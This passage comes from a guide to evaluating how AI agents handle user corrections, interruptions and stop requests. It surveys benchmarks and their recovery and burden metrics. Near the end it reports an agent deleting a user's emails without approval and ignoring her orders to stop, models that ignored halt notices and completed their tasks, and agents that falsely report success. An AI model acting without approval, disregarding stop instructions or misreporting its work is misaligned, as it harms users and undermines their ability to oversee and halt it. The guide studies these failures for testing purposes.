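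On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. These are 2025 models, and the definition of recovery is now more useful than the ranking. A change counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a person, even if it doesn't achieve the goal. Claude had a lower recovery rate than GPT-4o but a higher task score on the same tasks (69.9% against 59.5%).

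Many of the changes are also mild. In one example, a customer asks the bank to unlock a card and then disputes a $149.99 charge. The second request doesn't cancel the first, so the agent has nothing to undo. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their customers often announce the change explicitly. Good results on such tasks show that an agent can follow a conversation to its next topic, which is easier than abandoning half-finished work.

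#### Asking before the error happens

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, tests whether agents ask for information they need. The researchers took tasks from three benchmarks and deleted one or two pieces of each request, such as the deliverable, a threshold, a file's location or some background knowledge, to produce 285 incomplete versions. The agent can ask a simulated user questions, and the user answers only about the missing pieces.

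Pu and colleagues ran agents on each version to find out whether the deletion mattered. Some deletions made every attempt fail, some made the results vary, and others were harmless because the agents could work out what was missing.

On the 100 versions from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% without asking and 78% when it could ask. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The model scored 100% on the complete requests because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks it could already solve.

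Models differ greatly in how often they ask questions. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% when nobody could answer to 91% when somebody could. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and its score stayed at 79%. GPT-5.2 was therefore the better choice only when somebody could answer its questions. Both models have newer successors.

An agent that does well on LHAW makes some corrections unnecessary, but its score doesn't measure what it does after a user objects. LHAW also leaves out requests with several reasonable readings, such as "pagination" in the web shop.

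### Natural errors or planted ones

Evaluators can wait for the agent to make its own errors or plant errors for it to fix. The agent's own errors are the ones users will encounter, but they differ from one agent to the next. In Duan and colleagues' data on three agents given a shared pool of desktop tasks, the first made 588 errors and repaired 46% of them, the second made 343 and repaired 66%, and the third made 271 and repaired 61%. The second agent may have repaired the largest share because it is the best at repairs or because its errors were easier to repair.

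A stronger agent's failures may also be harder, as with agent A in the earlier example. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* hypothesizes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. If so, an agent's recovery rate could fall even as the agent improves at everything.

Planting the same error for every agent solves this problem, and the evaluator knows exactly what needs fixing. However, the agent may treat a planted error differently from one it made itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. Across 14 models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer.

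These were mostly mathematics problems, and the models weren't trained to reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the gap may be much smaller in current agents. Tsui's result suggests that models are more critical of other people's errors than of their own, but the agents in SWE-Residual accepted inherited work far too readily. It is therefore hard to predict whether a planted error will make an agent look better or worse than it is.

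An agent that does badly with a planted error may be struggling more with another model's history than with the error. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model begin programming tasks and then switched to a stronger one. With the full history, the stronger model closed 47% of the gap between the two models' solo pass rates in the Claude family and 36% in the GPT family. With the edited files but no history, it closed 64% and 84%. Letta also found that the full history was the worst starting point.

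The agent's history and the files also have to agree. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) used 319 saved states in which an agent had stored a wrong value. When the researchers rewrote the history to say that the agent had stored the right value, but left the wrong value in place, the share of remaining targets that the agent got right fell from 50% to 44%. Planting an error in the files but not in the history risks creating the same kind of mismatch.

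A compromise is to record natural errors once and give the same ones to every agent. *PivotOPD* (2026) does this with 72 mistakes in a simulated household, replaying each one eight times for every model it compares. The errors are real and the comparison is fair, but most of the agents are still dealing with a mistake they didn't make. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) uses recorded errors for realism and adds 14 planted types for variety.

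Evaluators should choose which errors to test based on the claim they want to support. To predict how often one product's users will get a successful repair, they need that product's own errors. Using the same errors for every agent is better for ranking several agents. A study that uses both kinds of errors should report the results separately.

The effect of a correction also depends on when in the run the error occurs. *AndroidFlux* (2026), which covers 312 failures by phone-operating agents, compared two remedies. Returning the agent to the step before the error raised success by 8.76 points for early failures but only 3.41 for late ones. Giving it one correct action to continue from barely helped with early failures but raised success by 5.86 points for late ones. A benchmark with mostly early errors could therefore favour a different remedy from one with mostly late errors.

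### A checklist for specifying the target

Before running anything, an evaluator should write down:

- who causes the problem and who notices it;
- whether the user is correcting a mistake, supplying information, changing the goal or withdrawing a request, with a separate score for each;
- how much the message gives away, from "still broken" to the exact line at fault;
- whether the error is the agent's own, a recording of another agent's or planted, and how much of the earlier history the agent sees;
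- how far into the run the error occurs and how much later the user mentions it;
- whether "recovered" means that the agent acknowledged the problem, tried to fix it or left the work fully correct.

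## Choose measures of recovery and of the user's effort

A developer comparing two agents wants to know how much work each will finish and how much of her time it will take. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other, so an evaluator needs several measures. Each measure needs a numerator, a denominator and an allowance, which is the number of corrections, actions or later turns after which the evaluator stops counting.

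| Measure | What to count | Out of | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | Runs whose final state passes every check | All runs | The whole run |
| Recovery rate | Failed states that become fully correct | Failed states that the user tried to correct | A stated number of corrections |
| Success within *k* actions | Runs that reach the goal as the user last stated it | All runs in which the user stepped in | *k* actions after the user's message |
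| Retention | Behaviours that keep working | Behaviours that worked once and have a later check | The rest of the run |
| Repeated errors | Corrections after which the agent makes the same mistake again | Corrections followed by another chance to make it | The rest of the run, or a stated number of later sessions |
| User burden | Corrective messages | All runs, or successful runs | The whole run |

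### Final success

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines final success strictly. In its benchmark, FeatureLoop, a simulated user adds requirements to a program in stages and reports failures. A run succeeds only if the final program meets the requirements from every stage and everything that worked in the original project still works.

The choice of denominator can greatly change a success rate. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested assistants in three-request conversations. The best agent resolved 69.6% of the requests but all three in only 39.8% of the conversations, so a reader who isn't told the denominator could misjudge the success rate by about 30 points.

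When an agent attempts each task more than once, its success rate can also depend on how the attempts are combined. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from recorded coding sessions, had each agent attempt every task twice, scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and set the pass mark at 0.85. If an agent scores 1.00 and 0.75 on a task, the task counts as half a success by the share of attempts passed, a success by the average score of 0.875, and a failure if both attempts must pass. The paper reports the success rate under all three rules, which for its leading model was 63%, 59% and 52%.

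Measuring only final success also misses the errors an agent recovered from during the run. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that the agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs.

### Recovery rate

The recovery rate is *r* from the earlier formula, extended to any number of corrections. FeatureLoop's version is Recover@1 with one correction and Recover@2 with two. It is the share of stages that pass within the allowed number of corrections, among those that failed their checks after the agent's first response and then triggered a failure report.

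Recover@1 and Recover@2 have the same denominator, the number of stages that failed initially. If ten stages fail, and the agent repairs four after one correction and two more after a second, Recover@1 is 40% and Recover@2 is 60%. Dividing the two later repairs by the six stages still failing gives 33%, which measures how often a second correction works when the first didn't.

The denominator of a recovery rate should be the number of recovery opportunities, not the number of messages. The simulated user in FeatureLoop sent 1,723 failure reports, but there were only 733 recovery opportunities. The user sent two reports for most failed stages, and another 352 reports concerned stages for which the first response had no usable test result.

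The evaluator also has to define "repaired". *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), which studied solutions to programming puzzles, counts an error as fixed if the next attempt passes more test cases than the last one. By that rule, going from three passing tests out of ten to four is a fix, although the user still has broken code. A change that makes one test pass and another fail is not a fix. The rule is useful for showing which kinds of error respond to feedback, but it is little help in judging when the user can stop sending messages.

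The same help can also affect strict and loose measures of recovery differently. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, ten models continued from the same saved states. They received a plan for the correction in one condition and the exact tool calls in another. The share of runs that corrected the error was 14.4 percentage points higher with the exact calls than with the plan. The share that recovered completely, a stricter standard, was only 3.3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

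Under either definition, two agents' recovery rates may refer to failures of unequal difficulty.

### Success within *k* actions of a correction

A recovery rate that counts corrections doesn't reveal how long the agent took over each one. It might have repaired the work in two actions or in forty. *When Users Change Their Mind*, the study of web agents whose users add, revise or retract requirements during the run, counts actions instead:

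SR(*k*) = runs that reach the final goal within *k* actions of the interruption ÷ all interrupted runs

The final goal is whatever the user wants after the last message, so an agent that completes the original request gets no credit if the request has changed. Suppose three of ten interrupted runs reach the goal, after 4, 6 and 15 actions. Then SR(5) is 10%, SR(10) is 20% and SR(20) is 30%. Plotting the rate against *k* distinguishes agents that are slow to adapt from agents that never do. The same formula works for corrections if actions are counted from when the user points out the mistake.

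Some runs would have reached the goal without the user's update. The study therefore repeats each task without the update and judges the result against the same final goal. The difference between the curves with and without the update is a better estimate of what the agent did with it than the height of either curve.

An action is a rough unit of work, because one agent may edit one file per action while another edits ten with a script. Action counts can also miss extra work. When users added a requirement, Claude Haiku 4.5 took almost exactly as many actions as it did without the addition, but it generated about 1,700 more tokens per run. Comparisons at a given *k* need a common harness, and it is useful to report token counts as well.

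A limit on actions also saves money, because agents are bad at recognising when they can no longer recover. According to *Failure as a Process*, only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after the error became unrecoverable.

### Retention

Suppose the developer of the web shop gets her numbered pages in turn 2. In turn 4 the agent breaks them while adding a search filter, and in turn 5 it repairs them after she complains. The pages pass a check at the end of the run, but by Feng and colleagues' definition the agent didn't retain them, because a behaviour has to pass at every later stage as well as at the end. This definition is better for measuring the user's experience, since she had to notice the damage and report it. An evaluator who cares only about the delivered program could check retention once, at the end.

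The denominator of the retention rate includes only behaviours that passed at least once and had a check at a later stage, so the rate can miss real losses. GPT-6 Astra had perfect retention in FeatureLoop, although its logs contain two regressions that fell outside the denominator. An agent that gets few behaviours working also has few to lose, so evaluators should report the number of behaviours in the denominator alongside the rate.

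Models can also undo repairs. *SecondChance* counts corrections that a later state reverses. With a plan to help them, models corrected the error in 84 runs on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, and then undid the correction in 13 of them. On two other benchmarks, they undid 4 of 58 corrections and 1 of 26. In a separate test, the harness made the correction itself and recorded it in the model's history, yet the model undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Evaluators who report a recovery rate should therefore specify whether a repair counts as soon as the checks pass or only if it lasts to the end of the run.

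### Repeated errors after a correction

An agent can fix a mistake and still not learn from the correction. Suppose the developer says that every list in the shop should have numbered pages. The agent fixes the product list, but two turns later it builds an order history that scrolls instead. Retention is perfect because nothing that worked has broken, but the developer has to make the same complaint again.

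Sometimes the correction has no effect even on the work it addresses. In one session that Baumann and colleagues describe, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. It never checked its assumption about which setting was responsible.

To count repeats, the evaluator needs a rule for when two mistakes count as the same. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests memory in agents that handle simulated objects, uses a narrow rule for failed interactions. Retrying a drawer that has already proved unusable is a repeated error, but trying a different drawer is not. The score records only whether a run contains any repeat, so an agent that retries the drawer twice scores the same as one that retries it once. The number of repeats also matters to a user who has to object each time.

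The denominator is harder to get right. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a project that wrote a rule after each type of mistake and then found no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures" across nine types of mistake. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because no rule had more than ten later sessions, so the 74 exposures are largely the same few sessions counted once per rule. They also appear to include every later session, even those where the agent had no opportunity to repeat the mistake. For example, an agent can't break a rule about log messages in a session where it writes none. A better denominator would include only the occasions when the old mistake was possible.

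### User burden

The usual measure of burden is the number of messages in which the user has to correct the agent. Wu and colleagues use a slightly broader count:

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A correction asserts that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A nudge only implies doubt, as in "are you sure this handles an empty list?" New requests, neutral checks, approvals and background information don't count. A message can have several labels, so "that's still wrong, and please add a search box" counts as one correction despite the new request. Wu and colleagues average the count over the two attempts at each task and then over all tasks. They report this average and the correctness score separately, side by side.

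A count of corrections shows how often an agent needed correcting, not whether the corrections worked. An agent that repairs its code after the second complaint has a count of two, and so does an agent that ignores two complaints before the user gives up. Wu and colleagues found that models with higher success rates needed fewer corrections, but this doesn't show that those models made better use of the corrections they got.

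Corrections and new requirements should be counted separately. In FeatureLoop, all the agents received a similar number of new requirements, between 2.2 and 2.4 per task, because the tasks largely determined that number. The number of corrections depended on the agent and ranged from 1.9 to 4.0. Counting both together would have made the relative difference between agents look smaller.

Feng and colleagues calculate tokens per success by dividing the tokens from all runs, including failures, by the number of successful runs. Corrections per success can be calculated the same way, so that an agent doesn't appear to need few corrections just because it fails early.

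### Formulas that combine success with effort

Several benchmarks merge success and effort into one score, which makes ranking easy but requires a decision about how much a correction costs.

#### The length-discounted pass rate

*UserSWE* allows at most *K* turns and gives a task solved at turn *k* a score of

(*K* + 1 − *k*) / *K*

and an unsolved task a score of 0. With *K* = 5, a task solved at turn 1 scores 1, and each further turn costs 0.2. A turn without a code edit counts as half a turn. An agent that asks a question and then solves the task therefore scores 0.9, while one that makes a wrong edit and then repairs it scores 0.8.

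In this invented example, *K* = 5 and each agent attempts ten tasks. Agent A solves five tasks at turn 1 and one at turn 3, and never solves the other four. Agent B solves one at turn 1, four at turn 2 and three at turn 4, and never solves the other two. Every turn includes a code edit, and the user sends a correction after every failed turn until the allowance runs out.

A's discounted rate is (5 × 1 + 1 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.56. B's is (1 × 1 + 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.54.

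| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Length-discounted pass rate | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Final success | 60% | 80% |
| Recovery of initial failures | 1 of 5 (20%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Corrections per task | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Corrections per solved task | 3.0 | 2.6 |

A leads on the discounted rate because it usually solves a task on the first attempt or never solves it. B leads on final success and is much better at recovering from errors. A also received fewer corrections per task, but 16 of its 18 corrections went to tasks it never solved. A is the better choice for a user who can't supervise the run, and B is better for one willing to send a few messages.

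A's lead also depends on *K*. If the evaluator allowed a sixth turn and neither agent solved anything more, A would score 0.57 and B 0.58. The agents would have done the same work, but the formula would give late successes more credit. Solving one more task on the last permitted turn adds only 1/*K*, the same as finishing an already solved task one turn sooner. Most users would probably value the extra finished task more.

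*UserSWE* uses *K* = 5 for tasks with one issue and *K* = 8 for tasks with two. Success at turn 3 therefore scores 0.6 on one-issue tasks and 0.75 on two-issue tasks.

#### Comparison with the original user

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replay recorded sessions with new agents and a simulated version of the original user. The score for a replay is

success × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

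where success is the share of the user's goals that the agent met. Both message counts start after the opening request, so adding 1 puts that request back and prevents division by zero. If the real user sent three further messages and the simulated user needs only one, the agent's success is multiplied by 4/2 = 2.

The comparison adjusts for how demanding the original session was. However, scores can exceed 1, and long sessions can dominate an average. For example, a perfect replay with no further messages scores 10 if the real user sent nine messages, but only 2 if the real user sent one.

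The first message saved is worth the most. An agent that meets half the goals without further help scores the same as one that meets them all after a single message. Few users would consider half-finished work as good as finished work that took one more message. The message count can also fall when the agent does badly, because the simulated user abandons a goal after several turns without progress.

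#### Feedback-discounted completion

FeatureLoop's formula covers tasks with several stages. Each stage gets a weight according to when it passes:

| When the stage passes | Weight |
|---|---|
| On the first response to the opening request, or before the user asks for it | 1 |
| On the first response to a later request | 0.5 |
| After one correction | 0.2 |
| After two corrections | 0.08 |
| Not within two corrections | 0 |

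The score for a task is 0 if the final program fails. Otherwise, it is the geometric mean of the weights, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* weights. Taking the root keeps long tasks from scoring lower just because they have more stages.

Feng and colleagues give three examples that all end with a correct program. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.63. If the middle stage needs one correction, the weights are 1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the score falls to 0.46. If the middle stage is still failing after two corrections, the score is 0, even if the agent repairs it later in the run.

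The weight of 0.5 lowers the score for something that usually isn't the agent's fault. The benchmark labels 85 of the 147 later groups of requirements as dependent on information that wasn't available earlier in the task. An agent can hardly build those before the user asks, so a run without mistakes may score only 0.63. That score doesn't mean the agent did 63% of the job, though the formula is reasonable for comparing agents on the same tasks.

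#### The same ten tasks under each formula

The formulas differ greatly in how quickly they reduce credit. If each of the ten tasks above is scored as a FeatureLoop task with one stage, A scores 0.51 and B only 0.18, because a first correction removes 80% of the credit and B's three successes at turn 4 come too late to count. Under *SWE-WhatIf*'s formula, A scores 1.60 and B 1.13 if we assume that the real user sent two further messages in every session and that unsolved tasks met no goals.

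A scores higher than B under all three formulas, but its lead ranges from 4% to almost three times B's score. Readers can't tell from any of the three scores that B finished more tasks. An evaluator who publishes a combined score should also publish final success, the recovery rate and the number of corrections.

### Effort that message counts miss

Sending a correction is often the smallest part of the user's work. The user first has to read the agent's report, try the program and notice that something is wrong. Suppose one agent leaves a page that crashes when it opens, and another leaves a rounding error that affects one invoice in fifty. The first error takes seconds to find and the second could take an afternoon, but each counts as one correction in all the formulas above.

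Simulated users make this omission easy to overlook. In FeatureLoop and *UserSWE*, tests run after the agent's response, and a language model uses the results to write the user's next message. The simulated user therefore learns of any failure the tests cover without the effort a person would need to find it. An agent that wrongly reports success makes failures even harder for a person to find.

Message counts also depend on the user's habits. Each failure report in FeatureLoop covers at most two problems, so a user who listed five at once would send fewer messages about the same faults. Message counts also leave out the time users spend waiting. In *SWE-Together*, the average time per task ranged from 10.7 to 38.8 minutes across models, although Wu and colleagues warn that some of the difference may come from the servers.

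The best way to measure the user's effort is to time people while they check the agent's work. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can at least record the length of the agent's replies and the size of each code change, since somebody has to read both. A language model's rating of the conversation is not a safe substitute for measuring results, because Gholami and colleagues found that such ratings and task success can rank agents very differently.

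### Where the weights could come from

A higher success rate can require more effort from the user. *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* (Danieli and Gerbino, 1995) compared two versions of a telephone service for Italian train times. One asked callers to confirm almost everything, and the other confirmed details while moving on to the next question. The measures included the share of all turns spent on corrections and the share of partly misunderstood utterances to which the system still responded appropriately. The first version completed more enquiries, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the measures gave no way to decide which version was better.

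Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed letting users decide. They modelled a system's performance as

α × N(success) − (*w*₁ × N(cost₁) + *w*₂ × N(cost₂) + …)

where the costs might be the number of utterances, the time taken or the number of repairs. N rescales each quantity by its average and spread, so that seconds and utterances become comparable. Success is the agreement between the information exchanged and the correct answers, adjusted for chance. The weights come from a regression, a statistical fit that finds which combination of success and costs best predicts how satisfied users say they are.

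Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data from 16 users. One system had higher average success (0.83 versus 0.66) but needed more repair utterances (27 versus 10). The fitted weights were 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, so the less successful system scored higher overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

By contrast, the benchmarks' designers chose the 0.2 for a nudge, the 0.5 for a new requirement and the 1/*K* for a turn without deriving them from users' ratings. Fitting such weights for coding agents would require satisfaction ratings from people who had worked with several agents, and the results might not transfer. Walker and colleagues advised caution about applying one system's weights to another. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that in later experiments the method couldn't distinguish between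 groups of users. This limitation is serious here because a novice who can't locate a bug and an expert who spots it at once are unlikely to find a correction equally burdensome.

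## Interrupt a run at a chosen point

A user may interrupt an agent before it has done much or after it has built half of the wrong thing. To compare agents at the same stage of a task, an evaluator can record a run, return to a chosen point in it and insert a message there.

### The procedure

One of the web tasks in *When Users Change Their Mind* asks an agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Partway through, the user adds that the journey starts at Randyland, elsewhere in the city. The test works like this:

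1. Split the task into an opening request and a later message, which together have a known correct answer.
2. Give the agent only the opening request, let it run to the end and save every action.
3. Choose the interruption point as a share of the run's length. At 60%, the message arrives after action 6 of a 10-action run and after action 12 of a 20-action run.
4. Reset the environment and replay the saved actions up to that point.
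5. Insert the message and let the agent continue, with its history and the open page intact.
6. Grade the result against what the user wants after the last message, and count the actions taken since then.

In a failed run of the Pittsburgh task, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the times.

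Interrupting each run at a relative point, such as 60% of the way through, is fairer than interrupting at a fixed action number, because action 12 might come near the start of one agent's run and after the end of another's. However, two agents at the same relative point may have done very different things, and one that has spent most of its run on the wrong page has little to revise.

The alternative is to wait for a particular event before interrupting. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) send the user's message only after the agent has done something that the message contradicts. In one of their tasks, the agent sends out a proposal for an indoor dinner, and the user then asks for an outdoor barbecue. This gives every agent something to put right, but the results provide little evidence about how agents handle interruptions that arrive before any damage is done.

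### InterruptBench

InterruptBench, the benchmark that *When Users Change Their Mind* introduced in April 2026, applies the six steps to 165 tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's management system. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task in three versions:

- *Addition*: the opening request lacks a detail, which the user then supplies.
- *Revision*: the opening request contains a mistake, such as a wrong date or product, which the user then corrects.
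- *Retraction*: the opening request contains an extra condition, which the user then drops.

The messages had to follow three rules. The opening request and the message together had to mean the same as the original task, the correct answer had to change if the message was missing, and the message had to sound like a real customer. The researchers reviewed every message by hand.

Six models attempted the tasks, with the interruption at 60% of the original run. Newer models have replaced all six, so the scores are useful mainly as an example of how to read such a test.

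The success rate rose quickly for about ten actions after the message and then levelled off. With additions, Opus 4.5 had solved about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from roughly 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 reached about 30%, 26% and 23% within 30 actions. A limit of ten actions would therefore have included most of the three Claude models' successes.

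#### Rescued and lost tasks

A task is "rescued" if it fails in the comparison run without the message and succeeds with it, and "lost" if the reverse happens. These are the results for Opus 4.5:

| Message | Rescued | Lost | Succeeded both ways | Failed both ways | Success without message | Success with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 70 | 1 | 21 | 73 | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 86 | 1 | 3 | 75 | 2% | 54% |
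| Retraction | 41 | 6 | 44 | 74 | 30% | 52% |

(The captions in the study's appendix swap the labels for rescued and lost tasks. The table follows the definition in the main text, which is the one that fits the success curves.)

With additions, the number of rescued tasks ranged from 27 for Mistral Large 3 to 70 for Opus 4.5, and no model lost more than five. The tasks that failed both with and without the message often used the most tokens. On these, Haiku 4.5 generated about 2,600 more tokens per task with the message than without it.

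The column for success without the message also helps check whether the benchmark's tasks require the message. If they all did, an agent that never received it would almost never succeed. This holds for revisions, but Opus 4.5 solved 50 of the 165 retraction tasks without learning that the user had dropped a condition. In those tasks, either the condition didn't change the answer or the agent ignored it. An evaluator could remove such tasks before comparing agents.

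#### Several messages, and different times

In another experiment, the opening request needed up to three messages, which could differ in type. The table shows the share of tasks solved by number of messages.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
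| Qwen3 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

Each message supplies information that the task needs, so an agent with one message seems to be missing the other two. The results therefore don't show that agents benefit from frequent interruptions. DeepSeek's fall at the third message is only one task out of 165, though the study presents it as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

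The researchers also moved the interruption to 20%, 40% and 80% of the run. Opus 4.5 solved 47.3% of the tasks when the message came at 20% and 57.0% when it came at 80%, while Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47.3% to 42.4%. The study concludes that large models do better with late interruptions and small ones do worse.

The data for the small models are unreliable. Haiku's results at 40%, 60% and 80% are identical to DeepSeek's on every website, and Mistral's at 80% are identical to Qwen's, which looks like a copying error. Among the large models, only Opus improved. It is therefore still unclear how the timing of a message affects web agents.

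Separate evidence suggests that late updates can hurt performance even when the model has taken no actions. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) changed mathematics and programming problems while models were still reasoning about them. Performance fell by up to 60% when the update came late.

### What the gap between the runs measures

InterruptBench compares runs with and without the message, so the gap shows how much the information helped the agent. Measuring what the agent lost by getting the information late would take a third run in which it has the complete request from the start. The delay did almost no harm if Opus 4.5 would have solved 56% of the addition tasks that way, but a lot if it would have solved 80%.

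StreamBench, the benchmark in *Revisable by Design*, includes this third run. Its agents plan events, arrange travel and publish reports with simulated tools, and a language model scores the outcome from 1 to 5. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the average was 1.99 when the agent ignored the user's message, 2.78 when it read the message and carried on, and 3.79 when it had all the information from the start. Reading the message raised the average by 0.79 points, but getting the information late still left it 1.01 points below the third run. That gap is probably larger than in ordinary use, because every message contradicted something the agent had already done. Feng and colleagues make a similar comparison for coding in FeatureLoop, where one version of each task gives all the requirements at the start.

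InterruptBench also says little about *r*, because even in a revision the user is repairing her own request, not a mistake by the agent.

The procedure can test corrections if the evaluator instead interrupts the run just after an error. In the web shop example, the opening request would ask for numbered pages, and the evaluator would search the recorded run for the first edit that adds continuous scrolling. The replay would stop just after that edit, and the message would be "I asked for numbered pages". Someone has to find the error in each run, and the test excludes runs without one.

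### How the message reaches the agent

The replay in InterruptBench inserts the message neatly between two actions. In a real product, the harness decides when the model sees it. Suppose the agent is running a ten-minute test suite when the developer objects:

| Delivery | What the harness does | When the model reads the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Queued | Saves the message for the next turn | After the tests and all the remaining work |
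| Steered | Adds the message to the current turn at the next safe point | After the tests |
| Halted | Stops the turn and tries to end the running command | At the start of the next turn |

An agent may look slow to respond when the user's message is still in a queue and the model hasn't seen it. Evaluators should therefore record when the user sent the message and when it first appeared in a request to the model. They should measure from the send time when judging the product, and from the request time when judging the model.

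Steering doesn't undo what an agent has already done. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, the agent's program lets the current action finish and reads steering messages between actions. The system doesn't carry unused messages over to the next turn, so a correction sent just before the end of a turn can be lost.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists further failures to test for, which Joshi identified by building a desktop harness called Crewroom and examining others. For example, a harness may deliver a message twice because two of its components each keep a queue. Joshi's rule is that each message should appear in exactly one model request. The test sends messages while the model is writing, between steps and as the turn closes.

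A message can arrive during an action only if the action lasts long enough. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, gives some of its simulated tools a fixed duration of 60 seconds so that the user can ask about progress while they run.

The wording of the user's message also matters. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unofficial guide, advises users who send a minor request during a run to say that no restart is needed, because the agent may otherwise discard finished work. A benchmark that includes this statement has to include it for every agent.

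### How long an agent takes to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she agreed, but it began removing emails anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, and then ran to her computer to kill the processes.

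Screenshots in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* show that the agent later admitted to trashing or archiving hundreds of emails without approval. Yue thinks the inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the conversation to make room, and the summary left out her instruction, but she wasn't certain this was the whole cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files and might have missed some.

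Lost instructions explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue objected. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only "stop". If so, her longer messages may have reached the model as ordinary text, so that stopping depended on how the model responded. An evaluator should test several natural ways of telling the agent to stop, as well as the official command.

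#### Asking the model or stopping it by force

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether models stop when the decision is left to them. An agent was checking the health of a server, and after its first or second command it received a notice to halt, issue no more commands and report back. The notice appeared either in a command's output or as a message in the conversation. Munirathinam recorded whether the agent stopped at once, whether it mentioned the notice, and how many more commands it ran.

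GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini didn't stop in any of 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining task. They never mentioned the notice when it was in a command's output. When it was in the conversation, they mentioned it every time, but only after finishing the task. An evaluator who counted only acknowledgements would have given them a perfect score in that condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the notice in the command output.

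These models are all old, and the notice was issued on behalf of the server's operator rather than the agent's own user, so current agents may respond differently to their users. On a simpler task with six models, a harness that ended the run as soon as it detected the notice worked in all 120 trials, while the models stopped by themselves in 28 of 120. The harness's perfect score is unsurprising because it gave the models no chance to continue, and for the same reason this result should remain relevant longer than the findings about the models.

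#### When the harness says "stopped" too early

Even a forced stop can leave an action running. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in Crewroom's one-shot mode. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command finished and made its change.

Other systems also offer only limited ways to stop a run. According to *Airlock* (2026), the A2A protocol, which connects agents to one another, attempts cancellation but doesn't guarantee it. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, stops the run, but a tool call may already have started. CrewAI, another framework, has time and iteration limits but no stop command.

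Counting the agent's commands is therefore not enough. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proposes a rule that is easier to check: once the user has been told that the run has stopped, it may have no further effects. The study treats an effect as having taken place once the tool can no longer take it back, such as when the tool hands an email over for delivery.

Suppose an agent deletes emails in batches of 50, and the user sends a stop command just after the third batch begins. The harness reports success after one second. The third batch finishes four seconds later, and the agent never starts a fourth. An evaluator can take three measurements:

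- *Actions started after the request*: none.
- *Delay until the last effect*: five seconds.
- *Effects after the reported stop*: every email deleted in the last four seconds.

The agent looks perfect on the first measure, yet the user lost emails after the screen said that it had stopped.

The delay depends on what the agent was doing, so one stop per task isn't a fair sample. Joshi recommends stopping the run before a request goes to the model, while the model is writing, during a tool call, while the agent is waiting to retry, and while the harness is waiting for the user's approval. The approval case needs about thirty repetitions, because a late click on "Allow" can still start the action.

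### Undoing what the agent has already done

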